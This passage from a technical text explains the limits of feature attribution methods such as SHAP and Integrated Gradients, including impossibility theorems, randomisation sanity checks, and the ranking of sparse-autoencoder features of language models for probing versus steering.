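If the rankings are unstable, correlated features are a likely reason. Giving each group of correlated features a single importance, as in the earlier example of the two thermometers, shows whether the classifiers differ in how much they rely on the group or only in which of its features they use. For the diabetes data, this would mean grouping the cholesterol measurements before comparing the lasso with NIMO.

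The curvature check succeeds in Xu and colleagues' limitations experiment, which used data generated from x₁² + x₂² + x₃² plus noise with variance 1. Adding the squares and products of the features reduced the lasso's mean squared error from 5.31 to 1.01. Without these terms, NIMO did as badly as the lasso, because gⱼ cannot depend on xⱼ. A non-linear model can therefore miss curvature too, so its agreement with a linear model does not prove that the data are linear.

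If each boosted tree has only one split, the model's log-odds are a sum of separate curves, one per feature, so the model can represent curvature but not interactions. In the neoantigen study, XGBoost did best in tuning with one split per tree, with a balanced accuracy of 0.695, compared with 0.682 to 0.686 for deeper trees. Interactions therefore probably did not cause the disagreement over the gene. If deeper trees predict better, adding the product of the features suspected of interacting to the logistic regression shows whether their interaction is responsible.

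If the disagreement remains after the first three checks and after adding curves and products, the two classifiers probably rely on different features to reach similar accuracy. Deleting each classifier's top features from the other's inputs can test this directly. If they do rely on different features, the dataset has no single correct ranking. Someone who has to explain a deployed classifier should use that classifier's own ranking, while someone who wants to learn about the data should report both rankings.

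## Testing whether an attribution predicts the model's behaviour

An attribution alone doesn't show how a score would respond to a change in a feature, although people often use it to predict this. A large positive attribution for temperature doesn't imply that a slightly higher temperature would raise the score, and an attribution of zero for heart rate doesn't imply that the classifier ignores it. Deletion tests don't establish either conclusion, because they replace a feature with a value that may be far from the patient's own.

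### One attribution, two opposite slopes

Suppose a score depends on a single feature, f(x) = x² − x, and the input is x = 1. The slope there is 2x − 1 = 1, so a small rise in x raises the score. Let the reference be +0.775 or −0.775 with equal probability. The score is 0 at the input, −0.17 at the first reference and 1.38 at the second, so the average reference score is 0.6. With only one feature, completeness means the attribution must be 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. SHAP gives this value, and so does Integrated Gradients averaged over the two references.

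The function g(x) = 0.6 − 0.6x also has a score of 0 at x = 1 and an average reference score of 0.6, so its attribution is the same, −0.6. But its slope is different, at −0.6. Someone who knows only the score and the attribution can't tell whether a small rise in x would raise or lower the score.

The same thing happens with other scores of the form ax² + bx. With these references, the slope at x = 1 is 2a + b and the attribution is 0.4a + b, so one can choose a and b to get any combination of slope and attribution. For example, 6.5x − 3.75x² has an attribution of 5 and a slope of −1.

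As in the earlier cough example, the sign of the attribution can depend on the reference. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example x₁ − x₂² for a person with x₂ = 4. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, its Shapley value is −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the value is +12. The slope with respect to x₂ is −8 in both cases.

### The impossibility theorem

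Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, revised 2024) that this problem affects the whole class of attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of two scores are the sums of its attributions for each score. Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP are both complete and linear.

The theorem also needs a fairly rich class of possible models, in which behaviour near the input does little to constrain the scores further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

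Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's conclusion as a hypothesis test. The reader uses the attribution to answer a yes-or-no question, such as "Would a small rise in this feature raise the score?" Sensitivity is the probability of a yes when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the probability of a no when the true answer is no. Each figure is for the model on which the reader does worst. A reader who ignores the attribution and guesses yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 for any such guesser, and under the theorem, no way of reading a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher sum.

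The proof needs only a pair of models like f and g. Since their attributions are the same, any rule that uses only attributions must answer yes with the same probability q for both. The correct answer is yes for f and no for g, so the rule's sensitivity is at most q and its specificity is at most 1 − q.

To build such a pair of models with many features, one can start with two functions that behave differently near the input, such as one that rises with feature j and one that falls. The attribution also depends on the scores at the references, most of which are further away. One can adjust the scores there, without changing the behaviour near the input, until feature j has the same attribution in both models. Linearity allows this to be done one feature at a time. The shared attribution can take any value, so a very large attribution is no safer to interpret than a small one.

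### Results on trained networks

A theorem about the least favourable models does not show how well attributions work on ordinary ones. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, explained twenty test inputs, and used the attributions for two tasks. The first was to determine which way to move a feature, which a rejected loan applicant would need to know to get a better outcome. The second was to determine whether the network was sensitive to a feature at all, which matters to an auditor checking whether it relies on something irrelevant.

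SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which are not complete, could do better on tabular data. On images, all the methods were near chance. This may be because the gradients of image networks change sharply between nearly identical pictures, as Smilkov and colleagues found.

Part of SHAP's poor result on the direction task would be expected without any theorem. Even in a linear model, a feature's SHAP value has the same sign as its weight only if the feature is above its mean, so a reader who goes by the sign alone would be right only about half the time.

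### Where the theorem applies

The theorem does not apply to linear models because their slope can be recovered from the attribution. Suppose the weight on temperature is 1.5 and a patient's temperature is 0.4 °C below average. The attribution is −0.6, the same as for f and g, but dividing it by the distance from the average, −0.4, gives the slope of 1.5. This works because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. For f, the same division gives −0.6 instead of the true slope of 1.

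The theorem concerns the worst case, so we cannot use it to estimate how often a reader would be wrong. If we draw a and b in the score ax² + bx independently from a standard normal distribution, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have the same sign 77% of the time. This is better than chance, but the figure depends entirely on how we draw a and b. To rely on attributions in practice, we would need evidence that the models in question resemble the cases where attribution and slope agree, and the experiments on trained networks suggest that many do not.

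The theorem does not cover conditional SHAP, which can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. This is no reason to expect conditional SHAP to predict the model's behaviour better. With a single feature, conditional and interventional SHAP are the same, so conditional SHAP also gives −0.6 for both f and g.

Gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them either. By definition, they correctly predict the effect of a very small change, but a larger change can have the opposite effect. The slope of f at x = 1 is +1, which suggests that lowering x lowers the score. Lowering x to 0.5 reduces the score to −0.25, but lowering x to −1 raises the score to 2.

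Some features have no single direction of effect. *φ-Table* (2025) simulated data with known effects and fitted a linear model to the score using the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values. The linear model recovered the sign of every feature that consistently raised or consistently lowered the score, but many of the other high-ranking features had no clear direction.

The theorem shows that an attribution method satisfying its two requirements cannot guarantee a conclusion about the model's behaviour. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both. Sarpong and Commey therefore misread the theorem when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, making disagreement between methods unavoidable.

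*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when correlated features allow many equally good models. This problem arises from retraining. In the paper's analysis of boosted trees, one of two interchangeable features with a correlation of 0.8 gets about 2.8 times the attribution of the other. Averaging the attributions over many retrained models evens this out, but the average no longer describes any one of those models. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to a single fixed model, so averaging would not address it.

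### How much curvature an attribution can tolerate

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, help explain when the sign of an attribution can be trusted. They consider methods that are complete and linear and assign zero to features the model ignores. For a smooth model, such an attribution equals the gradient times the input's difference from the reference, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model have only a limited effect on the attribution, the model's curvature bounds the remainder.

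In the example, the average reference is 0, so the gradient term for f is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The remainder is −1.6, so the attribution is −0.6. The score 0.25x² + 0.5x has the same slope at x = 1 but a quarter of the curvature. Its remainder is only −0.4, so its attribution is +0.6, which has the right sign. Using a single nearby reference, 0.775, also gives the right sign for f, with an attribution of +0.17.

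Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the usual axioms are too restrictive and keep only linearity of them. They build attributions from simple functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In one version with two features, a feature's attribution is the average score with that feature fixed at its value and the other varying evenly over its range. This avoids the theorem's assumptions but doesn't answer the question about small changes. With a single feature, this version would return the score itself.

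In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly whether an explanation gives us any substantial information about the model beyond the prediction itself. They start with all the models that could have produced the prediction, then keep only those that would also have produced the explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models have lower Rademacher complexity than the original set, which means they are less able, as a group, to fit random labels.

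By this definition, a gradient is informative if we know the model is linear, because the score and the gradient then determine the whole function. It is not informative if we know only that the score is differentiable, because we can give such a function any gradient we choose at the input by changing it only in a tiny region around that input. The gradient becomes informative again if we limit its size and how fast it can change.

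SHAP uses scores from much more of the input space. Günther and colleagues show that it is informative for decision trees of limited depth, given enough data points, but not for trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one feature value with it. A deep enough tree can score those inputs independently of all the others, so the SHAP values don't usefully constrain the tree's scores on the other inputs.

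Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations are meaningless unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation stable. This is too strong as a criticism of attributions in particular. By their definition of "informative", even a million scores from the model would not be informative about an arbitrary differentiable function, because the function could take any values between the scored inputs. Any conclusion about new inputs needs some assumption about smoothness, whether it is drawn from attributions or from scores.

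To fix this, they propose publishing that assumption with the explanation. For a locally stable gradient, this means stating a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. For f, the slope is 1 at the input and changes by 2 per unit of x, so the reader can work out that it stays positive down to x = 0.5.

Stability can conflict with usefulness. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) proved that no single attribution method can always point towards a better outcome and also change only slightly when the input does. Suppose the score is x², and a person needs a score of at least 1 but can change x by at most 1. At x = −0.1 the person must lower x, but at x = 0.1 they must raise it. An attribution that changes smoothly between these two points must be zero somewhere, where it gives no direction even though the person could still reach a score of 1. Allowing several attributions for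 the same input can avoid this problem.

### When every SHAP value is zero

The conclusion that a model ignores a feature seems safer if the feature's SHAP value is zero for every case in the dataset. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that it isn't. Their example uses data that lie on a ring, but a smaller one is enough. Suppose the data contain only three kinds of case, all equally common, and the model gives these scores:

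| x₁ | x₂ | In the data | Score | SHAP value of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | −5 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |

The first two cases differ only in x₁, and their scores are 1 and −1, so the model uses x₁. Yet the interventional SHAP value of x₁ is zero for every case in the data. For the first case, adding x₁ when x₂ is unknown lowers the expected score from 0 to −1, because one third of the replacement values for x₂ lead to the score of −5. Adding x₁ when x₂ is known raises the expected score from 0 to 1. These two effects cancel, so SHAP attributes the whole difference between the two cases' scores to x₂, even though x₂ has the same value in both.

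The cancellation depends on the scores of −5 and 5, which belong to combinations that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this by shuffling each column separately before computing the SHAP values. The shuffled data include the missing combinations, and in this example the mean absolute SHAP value of x₁ rises from 0 to 0.67.

They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero for all such combinations exactly when the model ignores the feature on them. They also prove that a small average on shuffled data means dropping the feature has little effect on the predictions. The second result holds for Kernel SHAP's output even if it approximates the true SHAP values poorly. However, a large average on shuffled data doesn't show that the feature matters for real cases, because the effect may come entirely from impossible ones.

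### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model itself. One can check whether raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the score x² − x by computing the score at both values, which gives 0 and 0.11. With 47 features, checking a step up and a step down for each takes 95 evaluations, including one for the original input. The earlier SHAP calculation took 100,000 evaluations for one prediction and would not have shown whether each step raises the score.

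The search needs more queries if several features may change together, because there are far more combinations to try. If a share p of the inputs near the patient's own would lead to a different decision, a search of n random inputs finds at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, 20,000 queries give a sensitivity of about 88%, and 90% takes about 22,000, which implies that p is roughly one in 9,500. This many queries run quickly on a small network with tabular data, but not on a model that takes seconds to produce each score.

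Searching for an input that changes the decision produces no false positives, because any such input proves that the decision can change. A failed search is weaker evidence that it can't, since a small region where the decision changes may lie between the inputs tried. The inputs also have to represent changes that the person could make. Raising someone's income while keeping their tax payments fixed tests the model on an unrealistic case, as interventional SHAP does.

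Direct queries can also test an existing attribution. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) keep the features that an attribution selects, reveal random sets of additional features and measure how often the predicted class stays the same. This works with any attribution method and any classifier. By a standard inequality for random samples, about 740 samples are enough to estimate this rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features.

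Attributions can still help someone choose which features to query first, and they divide a score correctly among the features according to their own definition. But if someone has access to the model and a specific question about its behaviour, the attribution is at best a guide to the answer.

### Randomising the model's parameters

A much weaker requirement is that an attribution should depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer after another starting from the output, and compared each new attribution map with the original. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining anything the network learned.

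Plain gradients changed substantially, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A pixel close to its reference value gets almost no attribution whatever the weights are, so the shape of the picture remains visible even when randomising the weights changes the signs.

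In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. This resembles the shuffled-label control in the neoantigen study. Gradients again changed a lot, while Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit.

Later work has shown that the randomisation check should not be used to choose between methods, although many researchers have used it that way. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. The check therefore favours methods with noisy maps, such as plain gradients.

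They also explain why a good map should keep some of its structure after the top layers are randomised. The lower layers stay intact, so if they don't respond to a smooth patch of lake, an accurate map should show that patch as irrelevant both before and after randomisation. In their own experiments, Guided Backpropagation did worse than gradients on the randomisation check but clearly better when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction.

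The results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed the sanity check, because they highlighted that object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for networks with random weights.

Passing the check is no evidence that an attribution predicts the model's behaviour. For scores of the form ax² + bx, the attribution 0.4a + b would pass because it changes with almost any change in a and b. But any given value of this attribution is compatible with every possible slope.

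Researchers still use the check in 2026, usually with more modest aims. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of an image network and treats the result only as a complementary diagnostic, citing Binder and colleagues' objections. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies the check to a method whose maps can look like an edge detector's output. On 100 images, maps from the trained network and a fully randomised one had a mean correlation of 0.28, and the regions they selected overlapped by only 4%. This is good evidence that the method does more than detect edges, but random maps would have scored even better on this check.

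## Ranking the internal features of language models

A classifier can take the internal features of a language model as its inputs. Ranking these features can help explain the classifier or find the features that drive the language model. A ranking that is exact as an explanation of the classifier can be poor for the second purpose.

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts something from these activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. Single activations are hard to interpret, so researchers often give the probe the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given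 text. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov explain in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. Adding up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, approximately reconstructs the original activations.

### Explaining the probe or the language model

A linear probe's weights are the exact gradient of its score. The language model uses the same activations to compute a different output, such as the log-probability of the next word. It never uses the probe, so the gradient of its output need not resemble the probe's weights.

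Suppose two features are always active together in favourable reviews, and the language model's later layers use only the second. A probe with an L1 penalty may put all its weight on the first. Switching off the first feature would then lower the probe's score, as its weight implies, but would not change the language model's output.

To find out which features the language model uses, researchers change a feature's value and run the remaining layers. Ablation sets the value to zero, while steering adds a chosen amount to it.

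### SHAP on 32,768 features

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) compared attributions with the results of such interventions. The study used GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. A logistic-regression probe with an L1 penalty classified film-review sentences as positive or negative with 76% accuracy. A network with one hidden layer, trained on 116 features that had non-zero weights in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences, had an accuracy of 73.5%.

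Both probes were explained with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the difference from the average input. On any linear model, all three methods give feature j the value wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) when they use the average input μ as the reference, so their perfect agreement on the linear probe is only a check on the code. The other probe is a network with ReLU units, so its gradient varies between inputs and the methods can differ.

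The researchers then steered GPT-2 with one feature at a time and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows the rank correlations between the scores and these changes across the 116 features. The "size" correlations use absolute values, and the "direction" correlations use signed values.

| Probe | Ranking | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
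| Linear | SHAP and the two gradient-based methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Network | Gradient times difference | 0.20 | −0.03 |

A high-ranking feature therefore tended to have a slightly larger effect on GPT-2, but its averaged attribution was not useful for predicting the effect's direction. The probe weights predicted direction much better. The correlations of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. In ten repetitions with 20 random features each, no result remained significant after a pooled correction, although the average correlations for the linear probe were similar (0.26 for the size of SHAP and 0.32 for the direction of the weights).

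The failure on direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences, and signed values cancel when averaged over a dataset. Those sentences and the 100 background sentences came from random parts of the same dataset, so the sign of the remaining average was mostly due to chance. The network's values cancel too, because swapping a sentence with its reference reverses the sign of every interventional SHAP value. The absolute values of the averages still carry some information, because chance differences tend to be larger for features that vary more.

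SHAP values for single sentences do not have this problem, but they correlated only very weakly with the effects of ablation. When the researchers ablated features that were active in a sentence, the mean correlation between the signed SHAP values and the effects was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the network.

The three methods agreed with each other far more than with the interventions. Their rankings for the network had pairwise correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. This agreement is expected because all three explain the probe, and it isn't evidence that any of them identifies which features GPT-2 uses.

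Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a phrase such as "it was wonderful" to the end, SHAP ranked a feature whose value had changed above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Global SHAP scores, which are the same for every sentence, did just as well on the additions, so the 79% result doesn't show that SHAP traced the added phrase.

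### Predicting an intervention from a slope or a gradient

The sentiment probe and GPT-2 had different outputs, which could explain much of the mismatch. Guo, Li and Chen removed that difference in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026) by training probes to predict the language model's own output.

The experiments covered four pairs of a language model and a sparse autoencoder, with models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. Each probe regressed the log-probability of the correct answer on one feature's score at the last token of the prompt. One prediction of an intervention's effect is the probe's slope times the average change the intervention makes to this score. The other is the gradient of the language model's output times the change in the activations, which takes one backward pass per prompt.

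For small amounts of steering, the gradient predicted the effect almost exactly, as expected from its definition. The probe slopes were typically 130 to 400 times larger than the measured effect, and 21–50% of them had the wrong sign, depending on the model.

Ablation is a harder test because it can change a feature a lot. In cases with a non-zero effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign 91–97% of the time, and the probe 17–35%. The probe did worse than random guessing, which would be right half the time, because it uses only the last token. It therefore predicts no effect for a feature that is inactive there, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong.

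The probe's low score is therefore partly due to which tokens it read. The researchers also fitted probes to feature scores averaged over the whole prompt, which removed nearly all of the zero predictions. However, these probes still predicted a different sign from the gradient in 16–54% of cases.

### Three sources of the gap

Guo and colleagues split the gap between the two predictions into three terms. For steering by one unit along a feature's direction u, let β be the probe's slope and γ the average gradient of the language model's output with respect to the activations h. Let v = Cov(h, u·h) / Var(u·h), which is the activation pattern of the feature's score. Adding and subtracting v·γ gives

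β − u·γ = (β − v·γ) + (v·γ − u·γ).

The first bracket is the difference between a slope fitted across prompts and the average slope at each prompt. The difference is zero by Stein's lemma if the activations are normally distributed, but it can be large otherwise. The second bracket is omitted-variable bias, which arises because other activations vary with the feature in ordinary text, while steering changes the feature alone. For features chosen by FDFI, an importance method that accounts for correlations, each bracket was typically 0.4 to 0.9 times the size of the slope.

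Ablation adds a third term because the size of the change varies between prompts, while the probe's prediction uses only the average change. If the language model is more sensitive to a feature when the feature is more active, the average of the change times the gradient differs from the product of their averages. The difference is the covariance between the change and the gradient, and it has to be subtracted from the right-hand side.

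Guo and colleagues give a small example of each term. The last column shows the average effect of making the change in full:

| Source of the gap | Activations, equally likely | Output | Change | Probe | Gradient | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope across prompts | h = −1 or 1 | h³ | Add 1 to h | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Other activations | h₁ and h₂ always equal | h₂ | Add 1 to h₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
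| Varying change | h = 0 or 2 | h²/4 | Set h to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the probe predicts the effect exactly and the gradient predicts twice its true size. The decomposition measures the difference between the probe's prediction and the gradient's, which can differ from the probe's actual error.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the gradient's error to non-linearity in the layers after the change. Their correction adds half the second derivative times the square of the change. At h = 2 in the last row, the gradient predicts −2 and the correction adds ½ × ½ × 4 = 1, which gives the true effect of −1. The size of the correction relative to the gradient's prediction, here one half, also shows which predictions need checking. In a large language model, the correction requires one more backward pass for each feature that needs it.

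Guo and colleagues also prove that data on activations and outputs alone cannot generally determine an intervention's effect. Many functions fit the observed cases but respond differently when one input changes alone, as with the two thermometers that always agree. They report that over 99.9% of a typical steering change lay outside the range of variation in their data. That figure overstates how unusual the changes were, because they compared at most 11 prompts at a time, which can vary in at most ten of the thousands of dimensions. The problem still exists, but access to the language model's gradients avoids it for small changes.

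### Rankings for detection and for intervention

A probe's weights are the right starting point for explaining how it detects something, and multiplying each weight by its feature's spread ranks the features over a dataset. When choosing which features to change, it is better to rank them by the gradient of the language model's output times the planned change, and then try the change on the highest-ranked ones.

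Guo and colleagues provide good support for the advice on intervention. They chose up to ten features for each of 28 combinations of model and task and ablated them on new prompts. In all 28, ablating the features that the gradient method chose changed the answer's log-probability more than ablating those with the largest probe slopes. The gradient method's features also had a larger effect than the FDFI features in 23 combinations, but that advantage could be due to the choice of tasks. The test measured only the size of the effects, whether or not they were useful.

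The gradient's advantage also depends on the size of the change. When the steering was mild, the gradient identified which of the features selected by FDFI had the largest steering response per unit of change in all 28 combinations. It did so in 16 when the researchers added an amount equal to a feature's highest observed activation, and in only 5 at five times that amount, little better than the 3.3 expected by chance.

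Neither October study directly tests which ranking is best for detection. Xie and Al-Moubayed lost less than three points of accuracy when they cut the features from 32,768 to 116, which suggests that the remaining features kept most of the information about sentiment. But they also changed the type of classifier, and their filter required features to be active often enough. Their study supports the advice on intervention only indirectly, because it used the probe's gradients, not GPT-2's.

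Sadeghi and Becker (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, using three newer language models. They compared directions in the activations instead of rankings of single features. The directions ranged from the one that best separates two classes after allowing for correlated noise to the difference between the class means, which is also the activation pattern of the best linear classifier. They compared all directions at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

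Steering the model towards true answers with the best direction for detecting true statements had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference. In 59 of 60 cases across layers, models and both concepts, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detector was. A probe's weights describe the probe better than its activation pattern does, but this advantage does not carry over to steering a different system.

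Ranking features by the gradient alone is not enough for ablation. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told the language model Gemma-2-9B to give false answers about factual statements. They ranked its features both by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and by the gradient of its preference for "True" over "False". The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features. The researchers then ablated 16 features at a time:

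| Features ablated | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Chosen by probe alignment and activation together | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Highest by probe alignment | 6.1% |
| Highest by gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The gradient ranking ignored how active each feature was, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. Guo and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the change the ablation would make, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The success of the first row also shows that a probe can help find influential features if the ranking takes activation into account.

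Even when a weight ranking is used to explain the probe itself, it can depend on how the probe was trained. Tiwari and colleagues fitted logistic-regression probes with different penalties, and all reached at least 98% training accuracy. The top 30 features of the unpenalised probe had a Jaccard overlap of 0.62 with those of a mildly penalised probe, but only 0.07 with those of the most strongly penalised one.

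Testing features directly often takes little compute. Arad and colleagues used one run of the language model per feature, amplifying the feature while the model read the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measuring whether words associated with the feature became more likely. Keeping only the features that scored well raised the average score on a steering benchmark from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Features that responded clearly to particular words in the input rarely had a clear effect on the output, so the texts that activate a feature don't reliably predict what steering with it will do.
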